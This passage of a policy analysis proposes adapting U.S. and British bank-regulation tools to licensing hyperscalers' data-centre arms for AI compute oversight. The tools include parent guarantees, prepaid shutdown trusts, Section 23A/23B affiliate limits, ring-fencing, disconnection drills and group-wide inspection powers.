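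A parent can refuse to guarantee its bank's plan to restore its capital. The regulator must then reject the plan and treat the bank as "significantly undercapitalized", which allows the regulator to restrict the bank's growth and dealings with affiliates, dismiss its managers or force the parent to sell the bank. A parent that thinks the bank is worth more than the guarantee will probably sign. If the bank is hopeless, the parent may prefer to lose it, leaving no guarantee when the losses are largest.

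A separate law, the cross-guarantee that Congress passed in 1989, lets the FDIC charge its losses on one failed bank to any other insured bank under the same control. When the two main banks of First City Bancorporation in Texas failed in 1992, the FDIC expected losses of more than $500 million. The group's 18 other banks had less than $300 million of equity between them, so the FDIC closed those too. The FDIC cannot use the cross-guarantee to claim the parent's own cash or its securities and insurance businesses, and can use it only when a bank fails or needs a rescue.

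Owners challenged the law and lost. Meriden Trust had transferred nearly all its business to its sister, Central Bank, but kept its deposit insurance. When Central Bank became insolvent, the FDIC charged Meriden Trust with the $152 million loss, and an appeals court upheld the charge in 1995. That year another court rejected a claim that the FDIC had taken private property without compensation when it charged Maine National Bank, a solvent bank worth about $65 million, for the failure of its sister, Bank of New England.

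A compute licence could adapt this rule by making every licensed company in a group liable for the cost of closing the others' data centres. The rule would work well where a hyperscaler held each large campus in a separate subsidiary, because the group could not abandon one site without paying for its closure from the rest. But a claim that the rule takes private property without compensation might be harder to defeat. The court in the Maine case relied on the aim of making deposit insurance pay for itself, and data centres have no shared insurance fund.

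The largest American banking groups also use secured support agreements as part of their resolution plans, under which only the parent would enter bankruptcy while its bank and securities dealer stayed open. The parent therefore agrees, while it is healthy, to pass spare cash and other liquid assets to its main subsidiaries when specified warning signs appear. It commonly moves some of those assets into a separate funding company beforehand and pledges collateral for the rest. A creditor with a valid pledge is paid out of the pledged assets ahead of ordinary creditors.

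Critics argue that regulators should have insisted on a right to enforce these agreements for the bank's benefit and on public disclosure of the collateral. Without those terms, a parent's managers might send the money to a trading subsidiary and leave the FDIC with a larger loss. A compute regulator could avoid the problem by signing the contract itself and naming the data-centre arm as the company that must receive the money.

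### Whether parents help

*Are Bank Holding Companies a Source of Strength to Their Banking Subsidiaries?* (Ashcraft, 2008) provides the best-known evidence that parents do help their banks. Banks in groups that owned several banks got into distress less often than independent banks or banks whose parent owned only one. When they did get into distress, they were more likely to receive new capital, recovered faster and were less likely to fail within a year.

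An earlier version, Ashcraft (2004), combined year-end accounts for all insured commercial banks from 1986 to 1999 with regulators' confidential ratings, and counted a bank as distressed if its rating was 3, 4 or 5. About a fifth of distressed banks received new capital in a given year. Belonging to a multi-bank group raised that chance by about eight percentage points, after allowing for differences in the banks' size, equity and bad loans. The increase was about four points where the rest of the group was small compared with the bank, and more than 11 where the group's banks together had over ten times the bank's assets.

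For a licence designer, the most useful result is that expanding groups were more likely to support their distressed banks. Distressed banks whose parent had bought another bank in the past year were almost 18 percentage points more likely to receive capital than banks outside multi-bank groups. Expanding groups were also over ten points more likely to help than other groups of similar size and strength. Ashcraft explains that the Fed can hold up the plans of a parent that neglects its bank, and that investors financing the growth may also want the problem fixed. All four hyperscalers are adding data centres, so a regulator that could delay new capacity until the parent had paid for security at existing sites would have similar leverage.

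Banks in multi-bank groups also recovered faster. About half of all distressed banks were still distressed two years later, and group membership cut that share by about six percentage points. The 2004 version found that the advantage for distressed banks appeared only after 1989, and attributed it to the cross-guarantee. A parent that let one bank fail now risked losing the capital in its others, which made a rescue comparatively cheaper. The published article more cautiously describes the benefits as much larger after the reforms than before.

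Other explanations are possible. Large groups may buy banks that would have recovered anyway. Ashcraft tried to address this by comparing banks before and after they joined a group, which removes fixed differences between banks but not every reason a group might buy one at a particular time. Groups also move money between their businesses without any order from a regulator. Joel Houston, Christopher James and David Marcus found in 1997 that lending by banks in about 300 listed groups depended more on the group's cash and capital than on the bank's own. The capped guarantee and the end of a banking crisis also came after 1989, so the change in behaviour cannot be credited to the cross-guarantee alone.

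The results also don't show that the source-of-strength duty works by itself. Banks whose parent owned no other bank did worse than banks in multi-bank groups, although both kinds of parent were under the same duty. A hyperscaler with a single licensed data-centre company would be more like the one-bank parent, since it would have no sister company whose licence it could lose. Investors took the duty seriously at first, however. According to Ashcraft's review of earlier research, multi-bank groups' shares fell when the Fed announced its 1987 policy, and fell further if the group already had a problem bank.

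Levitin instead studied the largest failures of the 2008 crisis, including Washington Mutual and IndyMac, and found that the FDIC recovered almost nothing from the parents. Ashcraft measured help to banks that were still open, most of them far smaller, so the two findings are compatible. Together, they suggest that a regulator should collect support early, while the parent still expects to keep the business. Some economists object to forcing a parent to help at all, because the money may only postpone the failure of a bank that ought to close.

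### When the parent is bankrupt

A bank's parent is often short of cash just when the bank needs it, because most of its income is dividends from the bank, and regulators stop those once the bank is weak. Banking Exchange's *BHC Debt Storms Threaten* describes how this happened after 2007 to parents that had borrowed money and passed it down to their banks, and still had to repay it after the dividends stopped. Alphabet is in a much better position, because it could use advertising income to rescue its cloud business. Oracle is more like a bank's parent, because it depends more on its cloud business.

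If the parent goes bankrupt, its other creditors compete for the same money. Before 1990, a parent that had promised regulators to maintain a bank's capital could cancel the promise in bankruptcy, as a debtor can cancel many unfinished contracts. Regulators then shared what was left with bondholders and suppliers. Since 1990, Congress has required a parent reorganising under Chapter 11 of the Bankruptcy Code to keep any such commitment to federal bank regulators and to make up any shortfall at once.

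The 1990 rule can greatly increase what a bank recovers from its bankrupt parent. Suppose the parent has $300 million, owes bondholders $1 billion and has promised its bank $200 million. If the creditors shared in proportion to their claims, the bank would get a quarter of its claim, or $50 million. Under the rule it gets the full $200 million, provided nothing ranks ahead of it, and the bondholders share the other $100 million.

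The 1990 bankruptcy rule has two limits that matter for a compute licence. It protects only commitments, so a parent that has signed nothing can argue that the general source-of-strength duty doesn't count. It also covers only promises to bank regulators about insured banks. If Oracle promised a compute regulator to fund its data-centre arm and later went bankrupt, it might be able to cancel the promise and leave the regulator as an unsecured creditor. Congress could extend the rule to compute licences. Otherwise the regulator would need cash or collateral in advance.

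Payments a parent makes shortly before its bank fails can also be clawed back. Regulators pressed the parent of Bank of New England to put about $500 million into the bank before it failed in 1991. The parent's bankruptcy trustee sued, arguing that the payment had unfairly taken money from the parent's creditors, and the FDIC settled for $140 million. Parents' creditors have also won disputes with the FDIC over tax refunds. Groups usually file one tax return, so a refund caused by the bank's losses can arrive in the parent's account. American Banker's *Hedge Funds Outwit FDIC in Fight for Failed Bank Assets* reported that a judge gave creditors of Imperial Capital Bancorp a $30 million refund, after similar wins for creditors in the IndyMac, BankUnited and AmFin bankruptcies. The standard agreement with an industrial bank's parent includes a tax clause for this reason, and an agreement with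 a hyperscaler should too.

### What a data-centre parent should pay for

A bank fails when it runs out of money or capital. A data-centre arm can be profitable and still dangerous, for example if the parent has cut the team that watches for intruders. It can also be insolvent and harmless, if somebody keeps the doors locked and the power on while customers leave. A capital ratio would therefore be a poor test of whether the parent had done its duty. The licence could instead name what the parent must pay for:

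- **Security staff.** The parent would have to fund the guards and security engineers in the approved security plan, and could not cut them without the regulator's consent.
- **Safe shutdown.** Cooling, cameras and door locks have to work until engineers have dealt with the model weights and wiped the drives.
- **Custody of customers' models.** Some customers will not collect their files by the closing date. Someone has to store encrypted copies, and guard the keys separately, until each customer collects its files or agrees to deletion.
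- **Continued service.** Customers need a fixed period in which to move their work, and the arm must keep buying electricity and paying staff during it.

The licence would also need triggers for the parent's support that an inspector can check, in place of a bank's capital level. These would include a missed payment to the electricity supplier, security posts left empty for 60 days, and a decision to close or sell a site. The parent should pay the licensee or a manager the regulator has appointed, and the regulator should be able to sue the parent for the money. The bank regulators never settled these details in rules, which is a large part of why lawyers still argue about the source-of-strength duty.

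Some of the support cannot be bought in an emergency, since the arm may depend on the parent's login service, its allocation software and a few hundred engineers who understand both. Regulation Y requires parents to provide managerial as well as financial strength, which the Fed interprets as a parent board that does its job and knows the condition of its subsidiaries. The managerial duty should be more specific for a hyperscaler, which should promise to keep supplying the people and software the arm needs until the last site has closed safely, even if it has sold the rest of the business.

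### A prepaid shutdown fund

The regulator could remove most of the doubt about payment by collecting the cost of a shutdown in advance. The illustrative figures below assume a 500-megawatt site that takes six months to close, electricity at $80 a megawatt-hour, and another six months of storage for files customers have not retrieved.

| Cost | Assumption | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity while customers leave | 90 days at half power | $43.2 million |
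| Electricity while staff wipe the drives | 90 days at a tenth of full power | $8.6 million |
| Engineers | 400 people for six months, at $250,000 a year each | $50 million |
| Security staff | 100 people for six months, at $200,000 a year each | $10 million |
| Storing customers' files | 200,000 terabytes for 12 months, at $10 a terabyte per month | $24 million |
| Destroying drives and an independent check | Allowance | $14 million |
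| **Total** | | **About $150 million** |

With a 20% margin for unexpected costs, the fund needs $180 million. The group would pay $360,000 into a trust before switching on each megawatt, so a site with 100 megawatts running would already have $36 million set aside. An independent trustee would hold the money and release it only on the regulator's instruction. A properly drafted trust should protect the money from the creditors of both the parent and the subsidiary.

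If the arm leased the building at $100 a kilowatt per month, six months' rent would add $300 million, more than all the other costs combined. It would be cheaper to make the landlord agree, before the site opened, to let staff stay until the drives were wiped and to claim its unpaid rent afterwards.

If the buildings and chips cost $20 billion, the $180 million fund would be 0.9% of that. A guarantee copied from banking, at 5% of assets, would be capped at $1 billion. The guarantee is larger, but the parent may dispute it or be unable to pay, whereas the trustee already holds the fund. The regulator could ask for both, with the parent liable for any cost above the fund. Otherwise a parent might treat the $180 million as the price of abandoning its subsidiary. The regulator should also bar the use of the fund for ordinary spending, since a parent short of cash could use it to pay the guards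 and leave nothing for the shutdown.

American nuclear operators already work under a similar system. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses reactors, requires each operator to show that money will be available to decommission its plant and to report on its funds at least every two years. The minimum for a large reactor of the most common type is $105 million in 1986 dollars, which operators must adjust for the costs of labour, energy and burying waste. An operator can prepay, build up an outside fund over the plant's life, or buy a surety bond or insurance. It can also use a guarantee from its parent if the parent passes a financial test every year, but it must replace the guarantee if the parent stops passing.

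Most reactor funds grew over decades, partly out of customers' electricity bills. A data centre may close after three or four years, before yearly contributions have added up to much, so the operator should pay as each block of capacity opens. Prepaying costs a company like Alphabet little, since the trust would earn interest and $180 million is about 0.04% of its 2025 revenue. The hyperscalers would argue for the parent guarantee instead, because Alphabet would pass almost any financial test today, but prepaying would also protect the public if the group later sold the site to a weaker owner.

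The regulator would have to recalculate the sum every year or two, because the amount of stored data and the price of electricity change. Once an inspector had confirmed that the drives were clean and customers had collected or deleted their files, the trustee would return any remaining money to the company that paid it in.

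## Ring-fencing the data-centre arm from the rest of the group

A prepaid fund protects the money for closing a data centre, but while the centre is open, the parent can still weaken the arm by making it serve the rest of the group on bad terms. American law has limited banks' dealings with their affiliates since 1933 for the same reason, and the failure of Hamilton National Bank of Chattanooga, Tennessee, shows the harm these limits are meant to prevent.

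Hamilton National's parent also owned a mortgage company in Atlanta that financed property development. When the property market fell in the mid-1970s, the mortgage company ran short of money, and the bank bought many of its loans, including bad ones. The authorities closed the bank on 16 February 1976, when it held $336.3 million for about 120,000 depositors, according to the FDIC's *Annual Report of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation 1976* (1977). It was the largest American bank failure of that year. The FDIC put $24 million into the bank that took over the deposits to help support them. Despite the loan purchases, the mortgage company was also bankrupt by September, and its trustee and the FDIC were on opposite sides of a lawsuit over money held by the new bank, according to a ruling by Wilson (1976).

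The law already restricted banks' loans to affiliates, but the penalties were weak. A month after Hamilton National closed, the FDIC's chairman, Barnett (1976), pointed out that a bank under financial pressure might break the limits because the worst it could expect was an order to stop. He supported fines of up to $1,000 a day, which Congress authorised in 1978. In 1982 Congress also banned banks from buying low-quality assets from affiliates, a rule that would have covered much of what Hamilton National bought.

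### Sections 23A and 23B

Section 23A of the Federal Reserve Act sets the main limits on a bank's transactions with its affiliates. The Federal Reserve Board's *Transactions Between Member Banks and Their Affiliates* (2002), the rule known as Regulation W, explains how these limits protect a bank from its affiliates' losses and keep its public backing from extending to them. Section 23B, which Congress added in 1987, covers the prices and other terms of these transactions.

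A bank's lawyers would check a proposed deal in this order:

1. **Is the other company an affiliate?** The parent counts, and so does any company under the same control. Most of the bank's own subsidiaries do not, because the bank already answers for them.
2. **Is the deal a "covered transaction"?** Loans to the affiliate, guarantees of its debts and purchases of its assets or securities all count.
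3. **Is there room under the caps?** Covered transactions with one affiliate cannot exceed 10% of the bank's capital, and those with all affiliates together cannot exceed 20%.
4. **Is there enough collateral?** A loan backed by US government bonds needs collateral worth 100% of the loan. If the affiliate pledges company shares or property, the figure is 130%.
5. **Are the assets sound?** The bank cannot buy troubled loans from an affiliate at any price, with a narrow exception for purchases it had agreed to beforehand.
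6. **Are the terms at least as good for the bank as an outsider would offer?** This is the Section 23B test. It also covers deals with no cap, such as paying an affiliate for services or selling it assets.

An "attribution rule" stops the bank from using a customer as a go-between. If the bank lends to an outsider and the money ends up with an affiliate, the law treats it as a loan to the affiliate.

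Suppose a bank has $2 billion of capital, so its caps are $200 million for one affiliate and $400 million for all of them. It considers these deals in turn:

| Proposed deal | Result | Running total for all affiliates |
|---|---|---|
| Lend $150 million to its sister securities dealer, secured on shares | Allowed if the shares are worth at least $195 million | $150 million |
| Buy $40 million of sound loans from the dealer | Allowed, since the dealer's total is $190 million | $190 million |
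| Buy another $30 million of sound loans from the dealer | Forbidden, because the dealer's total would be $220 million | $190 million |
| Lend $200 million to a leasing affiliate, secured on government bonds | Allowed, and uses up that affiliate's cap | $390 million |
| Lend $20 million to an insurance affiliate | Forbidden, because the total would be $410 million | $390 million |
| Buy $5 million of overdue loans from the insurer | Forbidden at any size | $390 million |
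| Pay the parent $12 million a year for computer services | No cap, but the terms must match the market | $390 million |

If the bank then lends $10 million to a customer who uses it to buy bonds from the dealer, the attribution rule brings the dealer's total to $200 million and the overall total to $400 million. Both totals are then at their caps, so the bank cannot make any more covered deals. If the bank later loses $500 million, its caps fall to $150 million and $300 million. Regulation W lets the bank keep its existing deals, but it cannot enter new ones until it is back within the limits.

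Banks in the same group can usually deal with one another without caps or collateral if the parent owns at least 80% of each, because regulators supervise both sides. A compute licence could copy this exception. If a hyperscaler held ten campuses in ten licensed companies, those companies could move work among themselves freely, and the ring-fence would apply only when something passed to an unlicensed company.

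Congress has had to update the list of covered transactions as banks found new ways to take risks on affiliates. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 extended the list to derivatives, whose value depends on another asset, and to repurchase agreements, a form of short-term secured lending (Mannion, DeSimone and Wu, 2010, *Tightening the Regulation of Affiliate Transactions and Extensions of Credit to Insiders*). Yet the Congressional Research Service noted in 2024 that the Fed's rule still left derivatives outside the percentage caps. A licence that listed forbidden dealings between a data-centre arm and its affiliates would probably go out of date faster, since cloud companies change their internal systems every few months.

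### What happened to the limits in a crisis

Section 23A lets regulators grant exemptions that are in the public interest and consistent with its purposes. Until 2010, the Fed made these decisions alone. Omarova (2011), in *From Gramm-Leach-Bliley to Dodd-Frank*, examined the exemption letters the Fed published between 1996 and 2010 and argued that the exemptions made Section 23A irrelevant during the financial crisis.

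| Date | Bank | What the Fed allowed |
|---|---|---|
| August 2007 | Citibank, Bank of America, JPMorgan Chase | Up to $25 billion each in short-term financing for their sister securities dealers |
| September and October 2007 | Deutsche Bank, Barclays, Royal Bank of Scotland | The same, up to $13 billion, $20 billion and $10 billion |
| April 2008 | JPMorgan Chase | Loans and guarantees for businesses of Bear Stearns, the failing securities firm its parent was buying, up to 50% of the bank's capital |
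| November 2008 | Wells Fargo | Up to $17 billion of loans to Wachovia Bank, close to 40% of Wells Fargo's capital |
| December 2008 | Wachovia | Purchase of up to $7 billion of hard-to-sell securities from its sister dealers |
| December 2008 | GMAC Bank | Loans to people buying General Motors cars |
| April 2009 | CIT Bank | Purchase of three affiliates that held $5.66 billion of student loans |

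The first six banks could lend up to a combined $118 billion, though they may have lent less. Each bank's limit was under 30% of its capital, compared with the normal 10%. The Federal Reserve Board also exempted whole classes of deals by regulation. Its *Transactions Between Member Banks and Their Affiliates* (2009) let any member bank finance certain securities for its affiliates, citing "unusual and exigent circumstances in the financial markets".

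The Fed usually required collateral worth more than the loan, made banks revalue it daily, and often made parents promise to cover losses. Omarova doubted that these conditions did much, since several exemptions were meant to finance securities that nobody could value or sell. CIT, for example, had promised to protect its bank from losses on the student loans, but filed for bankruptcy less than seven months later, despite $2.33 billion of government capital. The bank was fairly safe because the government guaranteed the loans, but with riskier assets it would have been exposed despite its parent's promise.

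Her criticism of the years before the crisis is more useful to a licence designer. The Fed checked whether each deal was safe for the bank that proposed it and carefully limited that bank's exposure, but it did not consider what would happen if all the largest banks did the same. A compute regulator could easily repeat this mistake by approving hyperscalers' requests one by one without considering their combined effect.

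The Fed's defenders can say that the exemptions kept credit flowing and that the collapse of the dealers would have hurt the banks too, though nobody can know what would have happened without them. *Who's Looking Out for the Banks*, a law review article, finds a wider habit of waiving or weakening the limits, especially in crises, and argues that regulators put the group's stability ahead of its bank's condition. Regulators also grant exemptions in calmer times, usually for single reorganisations. FindKnowDo's *Fed Approves a Foreign Affiliate Transaction Exemption* describes one for a bank taking on a foreign securities business.

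Dodd-Frank ended the Fed's sole control over exemptions. The bank's own regulator now has a part in the decision, and the FDIC can block an exemption that puts too much risk on the insurance fund. Waivers under a compute licence should also need a second agency's approval, because the pressure to grant them will come at the worst time. A hyperscaler might ask to suspend the rules on internal training runs because a rival was about to release a better model, or because the military needed one urgently. The regulator should have to publish each waiver, set an end date for it and refuse any that would let the group stop keeping records, so that it could at least find out afterwards what the group had done.

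Omarova also explains why so much came to depend on Section 23A. Congress wrote it in 1933 to supplement the Glass-Steagall Act, which kept securities firms out of banking groups. In 1999, supporters of repealing that separation argued that Section 23A's limits on dealings with affiliates would protect banks well enough. Hyperscalers could similarly argue that ring-fencing the data-centre arm makes supervision of the parent unnecessary. But such limits work better when a supervisor can also examine the affiliates.

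### Britain's retail banks and foreign banks in America

Some countries have gone further and required groups to reorganise. Britain did so after a commission led by the economist John Vickers reported in 2011. Since January 2019 the largest banking groups have had to keep their ordinary retail deposits in a separate company, the ring-fenced bank, which cannot do most investment banking. The ring-fenced bank must have its own board and capital and deal with the rest of the group as it would with outsiders.

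The British rules on shared services are a useful model for a data-centre arm. A ring-fenced bank can generally buy services from a group company set up to provide them, as Barclays' banks do from Barclays Execution Services, so it does not need its own copy of every computer system and department. It generally cannot buy them from the investment bank. If the investment bank failed, the service company could still run the retail bank's payments. A hyperscaler could put its building engineers, purchasing staff and network technicians in a similar company, with contracts that continued if the parent went bankrupt or sold the arm.

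Matthieu Chavaz and David Elliott, economists at the Bank of England, found in a 2020 working paper that because groups could no longer use retail deposits to fund investment banking, they put more of the money into British mortgages and did less business in capital markets. Mortgages became cheaper, but the large banks gained market share and smaller lenders took more risk. The effect on safety is harder to measure, since no large British group has failed since 2019. The Vickers commission had estimated that its whole package would cost banks £4 billion to £7 billion a year, but that figure included higher capital requirements as well as separation.

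A compute ring-fence that limited the group's use of its own machines might have a similar side effect. Chips that the group could not use would go to outside customers, who would pay less, while the group's AI developers would have to find computing capacity elsewhere.

Britain has been loosening the regime. A panel led by Keith Skeoch concluded in 2022 that the benefits of ring-fencing would shrink as regulators became better able to close failing banks in an orderly way. In February 2025 the government raised the threshold for ring-fencing from £25 billion to £35 billion of retail deposits and relaxed some limits on what ring-fenced banks could do. The heads of HSBC, Lloyds, NatWest and Santander UK called for ring-fencing to be abolished that spring, though Barclays, which has the largest investment bank of the British groups, did not join them. In July 2025 the Treasury announced another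 review, to look at letting ring-fenced banks offer more to businesses and at wasteful duplication. Andrew Bailey, the Bank of England's governor, defended the ring-fence. Britain has also made an exception in an emergency, when the government exempted the purchase of Silicon Valley Bank's failing British arm by HSBC's ring-fenced bank from parts of the rules in 2023.

The United States imposed a different structure on foreign banks. During the 2008 crisis their American securities businesses borrowed heavily from the Fed, and their parents abroad could not always supply dollars. Since July 2016 a foreign bank with at least $50 billion of American assets outside its branches has had to hold its American subsidiaries through a single intermediate holding company. That company must have its own capital and risk committee and take American stress tests. The Congressional Research Service counted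 ten such companies at the end of 2023. The structure gives the American regulator a local parent company with money in the country, but it doesn't separate one business from another.

Branches stayed outside the boundary, which gave banks an obvious way around it. Lawrence Kreicher and Robert McCauley, writing for the Bank for International Settlements in 2018, found that foreign banks had reduced the assets in their new holding companies, partly by moving business to their American branches or abroad. Some of the decline was a real reduction in risk, but the rest only moved the risk elsewhere.

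This model would suit a government outside the United States. Germany could require Amazon to hold its German data centres through one German company with its own directors and funds, without claiming authority over the parent company in Seattle. But if the rule covered only data centres held in subsidiaries, Amazon could run new ones through a branch of a foreign company, as the banks did. The licence would have to apply to every data centre in the country, whatever the legal form of its operator.

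### What passes between a data-centre arm and its parent

A bank's dealings with its affiliates are mostly financial, but a data-centre arm also supplies its affiliates with computing capacity and receives staff, designs and software in return. Each banking rule therefore needs to be adapted separately.

| Dealing | Nearest banking rule | What a compute licence could require |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity for the group's own AI developers | Market terms | A written order and a usage record for each large job |
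| Shared staff | British service companies | The arm's own managers and security staff, with other staff under contracts that survive a sale or bankruptcy |
| Shared login systems | British service companies | A separate login for anyone who can control licensed machines |
| Chip design | Market terms | A supply contract covering spare parts and software updates for the chips' working life |
| Software that controls the cloud | British service companies | A copy of the code, and staff who can run and repair it without the parent |
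| Cash, guarantees and old buildings | Caps, collateral and the ban on bad assets | Much the same limits as for a bank |

The limits on dealings with affiliates need the least adaptation. Under the banking caps, an arm with $40 billion of capital could lend no more than $4 billion to the group's AI laboratory and $8 billion to all its affiliates. It could not rescue the parent by guaranteeing $20 billion of bonds. A version of the low-quality asset rule would also stop the parent from transferring to the arm empty buildings with 15 years of rent still to pay, which matters more now that hyperscalers sign such long leases. These limits would complement the parent's duty to pay by keeping money in the arm that the parent would otherwise have to replace.

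Applying the caps to computing capacity would be unworkable. A hypothetical arm might have a million chips of equal speed, with 450,000 used by the group's AI laboratory, 200,000 used by its other products and 350,000 rented to outside customers. A 10% cap would leave the laboratory 100,000 chips, a cut of more than three-quarters. For the laboratory to keep 450,000, the arm would have to own 4.5 million. At an assumed $30,000 each, the extra 3.5 million chips would cost $105 billion, excluding the data centres to house them. The arm would also need outside customers for 3.85 million chips, 11 times as many as it rents out now.

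Splitting the laboratory into several affiliates would not help the group much, because the 20% limit applies to all of them combined. The group would be more likely to move the laboratory's chips to a company without a licence, unless the law forbade that. The cap would then push the training runs that the regulator most wanted to know about out of the licensed arm.

The cap also measures the wrong thing. A bank that lends a tenth of its capital to an affiliate may never get the money back if the affiliate fails, but a chip that the laboratory uses in March is available to a customer in April. The danger in internal use is that the group hides a training run or skips a safety check, and it can hide a small run as well as a large one. The 10% figure could still be useful as a reporting threshold. If any internal project took more than a tenth of the arm's capacity, the arm would have to notify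 the regulator and a named executive at the parent would have to sign for it.

Section 23B's requirement of market terms transfers better. It makes a bank treat an affiliate at least as strictly as an outsider. A data-centre arm would likewise have the group's AI laboratory fill in the same order form as an outside developer, go through the same checks and have its use metered in the same way. If an outside customer has to describe a training run that uses 50,000 chips for 90 days, the laboratory would have to describe a run of that size too.

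Prices would be harder to check. That run takes 108 million chip-hours. The laboratory would owe $270 million at an illustrative market rate of $2.50 an hour, and $16.2 million if it paid only for electricity, at say 15 cents an hour. An arm that charged the lower price would forgo $253.8 million that it could have spent on guards and engineers. But large customers negotiate private discounts, so the group could choose a comparison that justified a low price. Tax authorities already have this problem, because they require companies in the same group to charge each other market prices across borders. In 2023 Microsoft disclosed that the American tax authority wanted another $28.9 billion from it for 2004 to 2013, mainly over how it had divided profits among its companies. A compute regulator cannot wait that long. It should rely mainly on chips, hours and dates, which a meter can record, and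 use prices only to check that the arm earns enough to meet its obligations.

Requiring market terms could also go too far. A strict reading would make Alphabet's researchers wait behind paying customers whenever chips were scarce. That might benefit customers, but it would do little to prevent harm from AI. The licence could let the group give its own work priority as long as the arm recorded when it did so and applied the same safety conditions to that work as to customers' work.

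The licence would also need an attribution rule. If the arm rented 50,000 chips to a small company that was training a model for the group's laboratory, the arm's records would list an outside customer, but the licence should treat the run as the group's own. This rule would not cover runs on capacity the group rents from other companies, such as the billions of dollars' worth that Microsoft agreed in 2025 to rent from Nebius, a smaller cloud company. Those runs would not appear in the arm's records, so the parent would have to report them.

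### Clouds that companies have already separated

Hyperscalers have divided their systems when a government or enough customers insisted, although they often say the systems are too closely connected to divide. They usually did so to keep foreign authorities or the parent's own staff away from local data.

Microsoft opened a separate German cloud in 2016. T-Systems, a subsidiary of Deutsche Telekom, acted as "data trustee" and controlled access to customers' data in two German data centres. Microsoft supplied the technology, but its engineers could not reach the data without permission from T-Systems or the customer. The service reportedly cost about a quarter more than Microsoft's ordinary cloud, and new features arrived later. In August 2018 Microsoft stopped taking new customers and announced ordinary data centres in Germany instead, saying that the isolation limited what it could offer.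 It closed the separate cloud in October 2021.

The closure of Microsoft's trustee arrangement is evidence of weak demand more than of infeasibility. The arrangement ran for five years, but customers could choose a cheaper and better Microsoft service instead. A compute licence would apply to every large site in the country, so customers could not avoid the extra cost by switching to a service from the same company that was not ring-fenced. They could still move abroad or to a provider below the threshold, and more would do so as the cost rose.

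Legally required separations have lasted longer. China does not let foreign companies operate cloud services there directly. A Chinese company, 21Vianet, has run Microsoft's Azure service in China since 2014, and two other Chinese companies run Amazon's. One of them, Sinnet, agreed in 2017 to buy the physical equipment for up to 2 billion yuan (about $300 million). These clouds have separate accounts from the worldwide services and often get new features later. The local company owns the machines but could not easily develop the service by itself, because it still depends on American software.

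Amazon has gone furthest in separating a cloud while still owning it. Its European Sovereign Cloud opened in Brandenburg, Germany, in January 2026. A new German parent company and its German subsidiaries run it, under managing directors who are EU citizens. It has its own login system, billing and network of internet addresses, and staff in the EU operate it. Amazon says the cloud could keep running if its connection to the rest of the world were cut, and that authorised European staff would have access to a copy of the source code in an emergency.

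| | Microsoft's German cloud | Amazon's European Sovereign Cloud |
|---|---|---|
| Years open | 2016 to 2021 | Since January 2026 |
| Who controls access | An unrelated German company | German companies owned by Amazon |
| Known cost | Prices about a quarter higher, according to reports | More than €7.8 billion of planned investment by 2040 |
| What still comes from the parent | Technology, updates and the decision to stay open | Ownership, chips, new software and long-term funding |

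The €7.8 billion includes buildings and machines that Amazon would have needed for an ordinary data centre, so it overstates the cost of separation. Separation adds cost by duplicating systems and staff. For example, 400 more engineers at $250,000 a year each would cost $100 million a year. The rule would favour the largest groups, because a company with 20 campuses could spread that cost over all of them.

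Amazon's design is the best available evidence that a hyperscaler can give a data-centre arm its own login and control systems. However, it has been open for only a year, and its ability to work in isolation has not been publicly tested in a real emergency. It is also meant to protect customers from outside interference, not to control the parent. The German directors may refuse an improper request from Seattle, but Amazon owns the companies and can replace directors or stop investing. A licence could close part of this gap by requiring the regulator's consent before the parent dismisses the arm's head of security or cuts the arm's approved budget.

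### The October 2025 outage

The failure at Amazon's northern Virginia data centres in October 2025 showed how far customers in one place can depend on systems in another. It began late on 19 October, Pacific time, with DynamoDB, a database service. One copy of the program that maintained DynamoDB's internet addresses was running late and replaced a new set of addresses with an old one. Another copy then deleted the old set as out of date, which left the service with no address, so other systems could not find it.

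Amazon repaired DynamoDB in about three hours, but the failure had spread to other systems. The system that starts new virtual machines, the rented computers on which customers run their software, kept its working records in DynamoDB. When the database came back, that system had more work waiting than it could handle, and engineers had to slow down requests while it recovered. Another service, which distributes traffic among machines, then developed faults. Amazon restored normal service after about 15 hours.

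Data centres outside Virginia kept running, but some worldwide functions, such as changing customers' access permissions, relied on systems in Virginia. A company in London could therefore have working machines there and still be unable to change who was allowed to use them. A data-centre arm with its own directors, bank account and licence would have the same weakness if its permissions system belonged to the parent.

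A data-centre arm that took its software from the parent would inherit the parent's faults, even if it were a separate company running its own copy of the system. Amazon switched off a faulty program worldwide after an outage, which suggests that data centres elsewhere had been running it too. The arm could reduce this risk by installing updates a few days after the rest of the group, but the delay would leave known security holes open for longer. The licence would therefore have to let the arm install urgent security fixes at once and delay only other updates.

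A regulator could find out which dependencies matter by requiring a disconnection drill. Once a year the arm would cut its links to the parent for 48 hours at one site, after warning customers and moving anything critical. Its staff would have to log in, change a customer's permissions, stop a training run and restart a failed machine without outside help. If they could not stop the run, the site would not be ready to hold a licence, even if its contracts with the parent were complete. If they could do everything except add new chips, the regulator could reasonably let the arm keep relying on the parent for that.

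## Inspecting across the group

A disconnection drill tests only what the data-centre arm's staff can do without the parent. To learn what the group trained last month, who approved it or why three security posts are still vacant, inspectors need documents and the recollections of staff, many of whom work for the parent or an affiliate.

| What the inspector wants to know | Useful evidence | Who usually holds it |
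|---|---|---|
| Who rented the chips | Account, payment and identity records | The arm or a sales affiliate |
| What an internal training run was for | Project plan, budget approval, test results | The group's AI laboratory |
| Who can control the machines | List of administrators, login records | The team that runs the group's login service |
| Whether managers cut security | Budgets, vacancy lists, resignation letters | The arm and the parent's finance department |
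| Whether the directors knew | Board papers and minutes | The parent |

A regulator with authority over only the data-centre arm can demand the arm's records, but it has to rely on the parent's goodwill for records held elsewhere in the group.

### What the Federal Reserve can demand

The U.S. Code's *Title 12—Banks and Banking* lets the Fed demand reports under oath from a banking group's parent company and any subsidiary, including on their dealings with the group's banks. The Fed can also examine the parent and each subsidiary for risks that could threaten the parent, its banks or the country's financial stability. During an examination, Fed staff can take sworn testimony and subpoena documents, and a federal court can enforce the subpoena. Anyone who wilfully refuses to comply faces a fine of up to $1,000, up to a year in prison, or both.

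Subpoenas reach only people and papers in places under American jurisdiction, a limit that would matter more for a hyperscaler than for most banks. Google DeepMind, Alphabet's main AI laboratory, is headquartered in London. An American court can usually make a parent hand over records it controls abroad, but cannot easily summon a foreign researcher. A compute licence could require the parent to make staff available for interview wherever they work.

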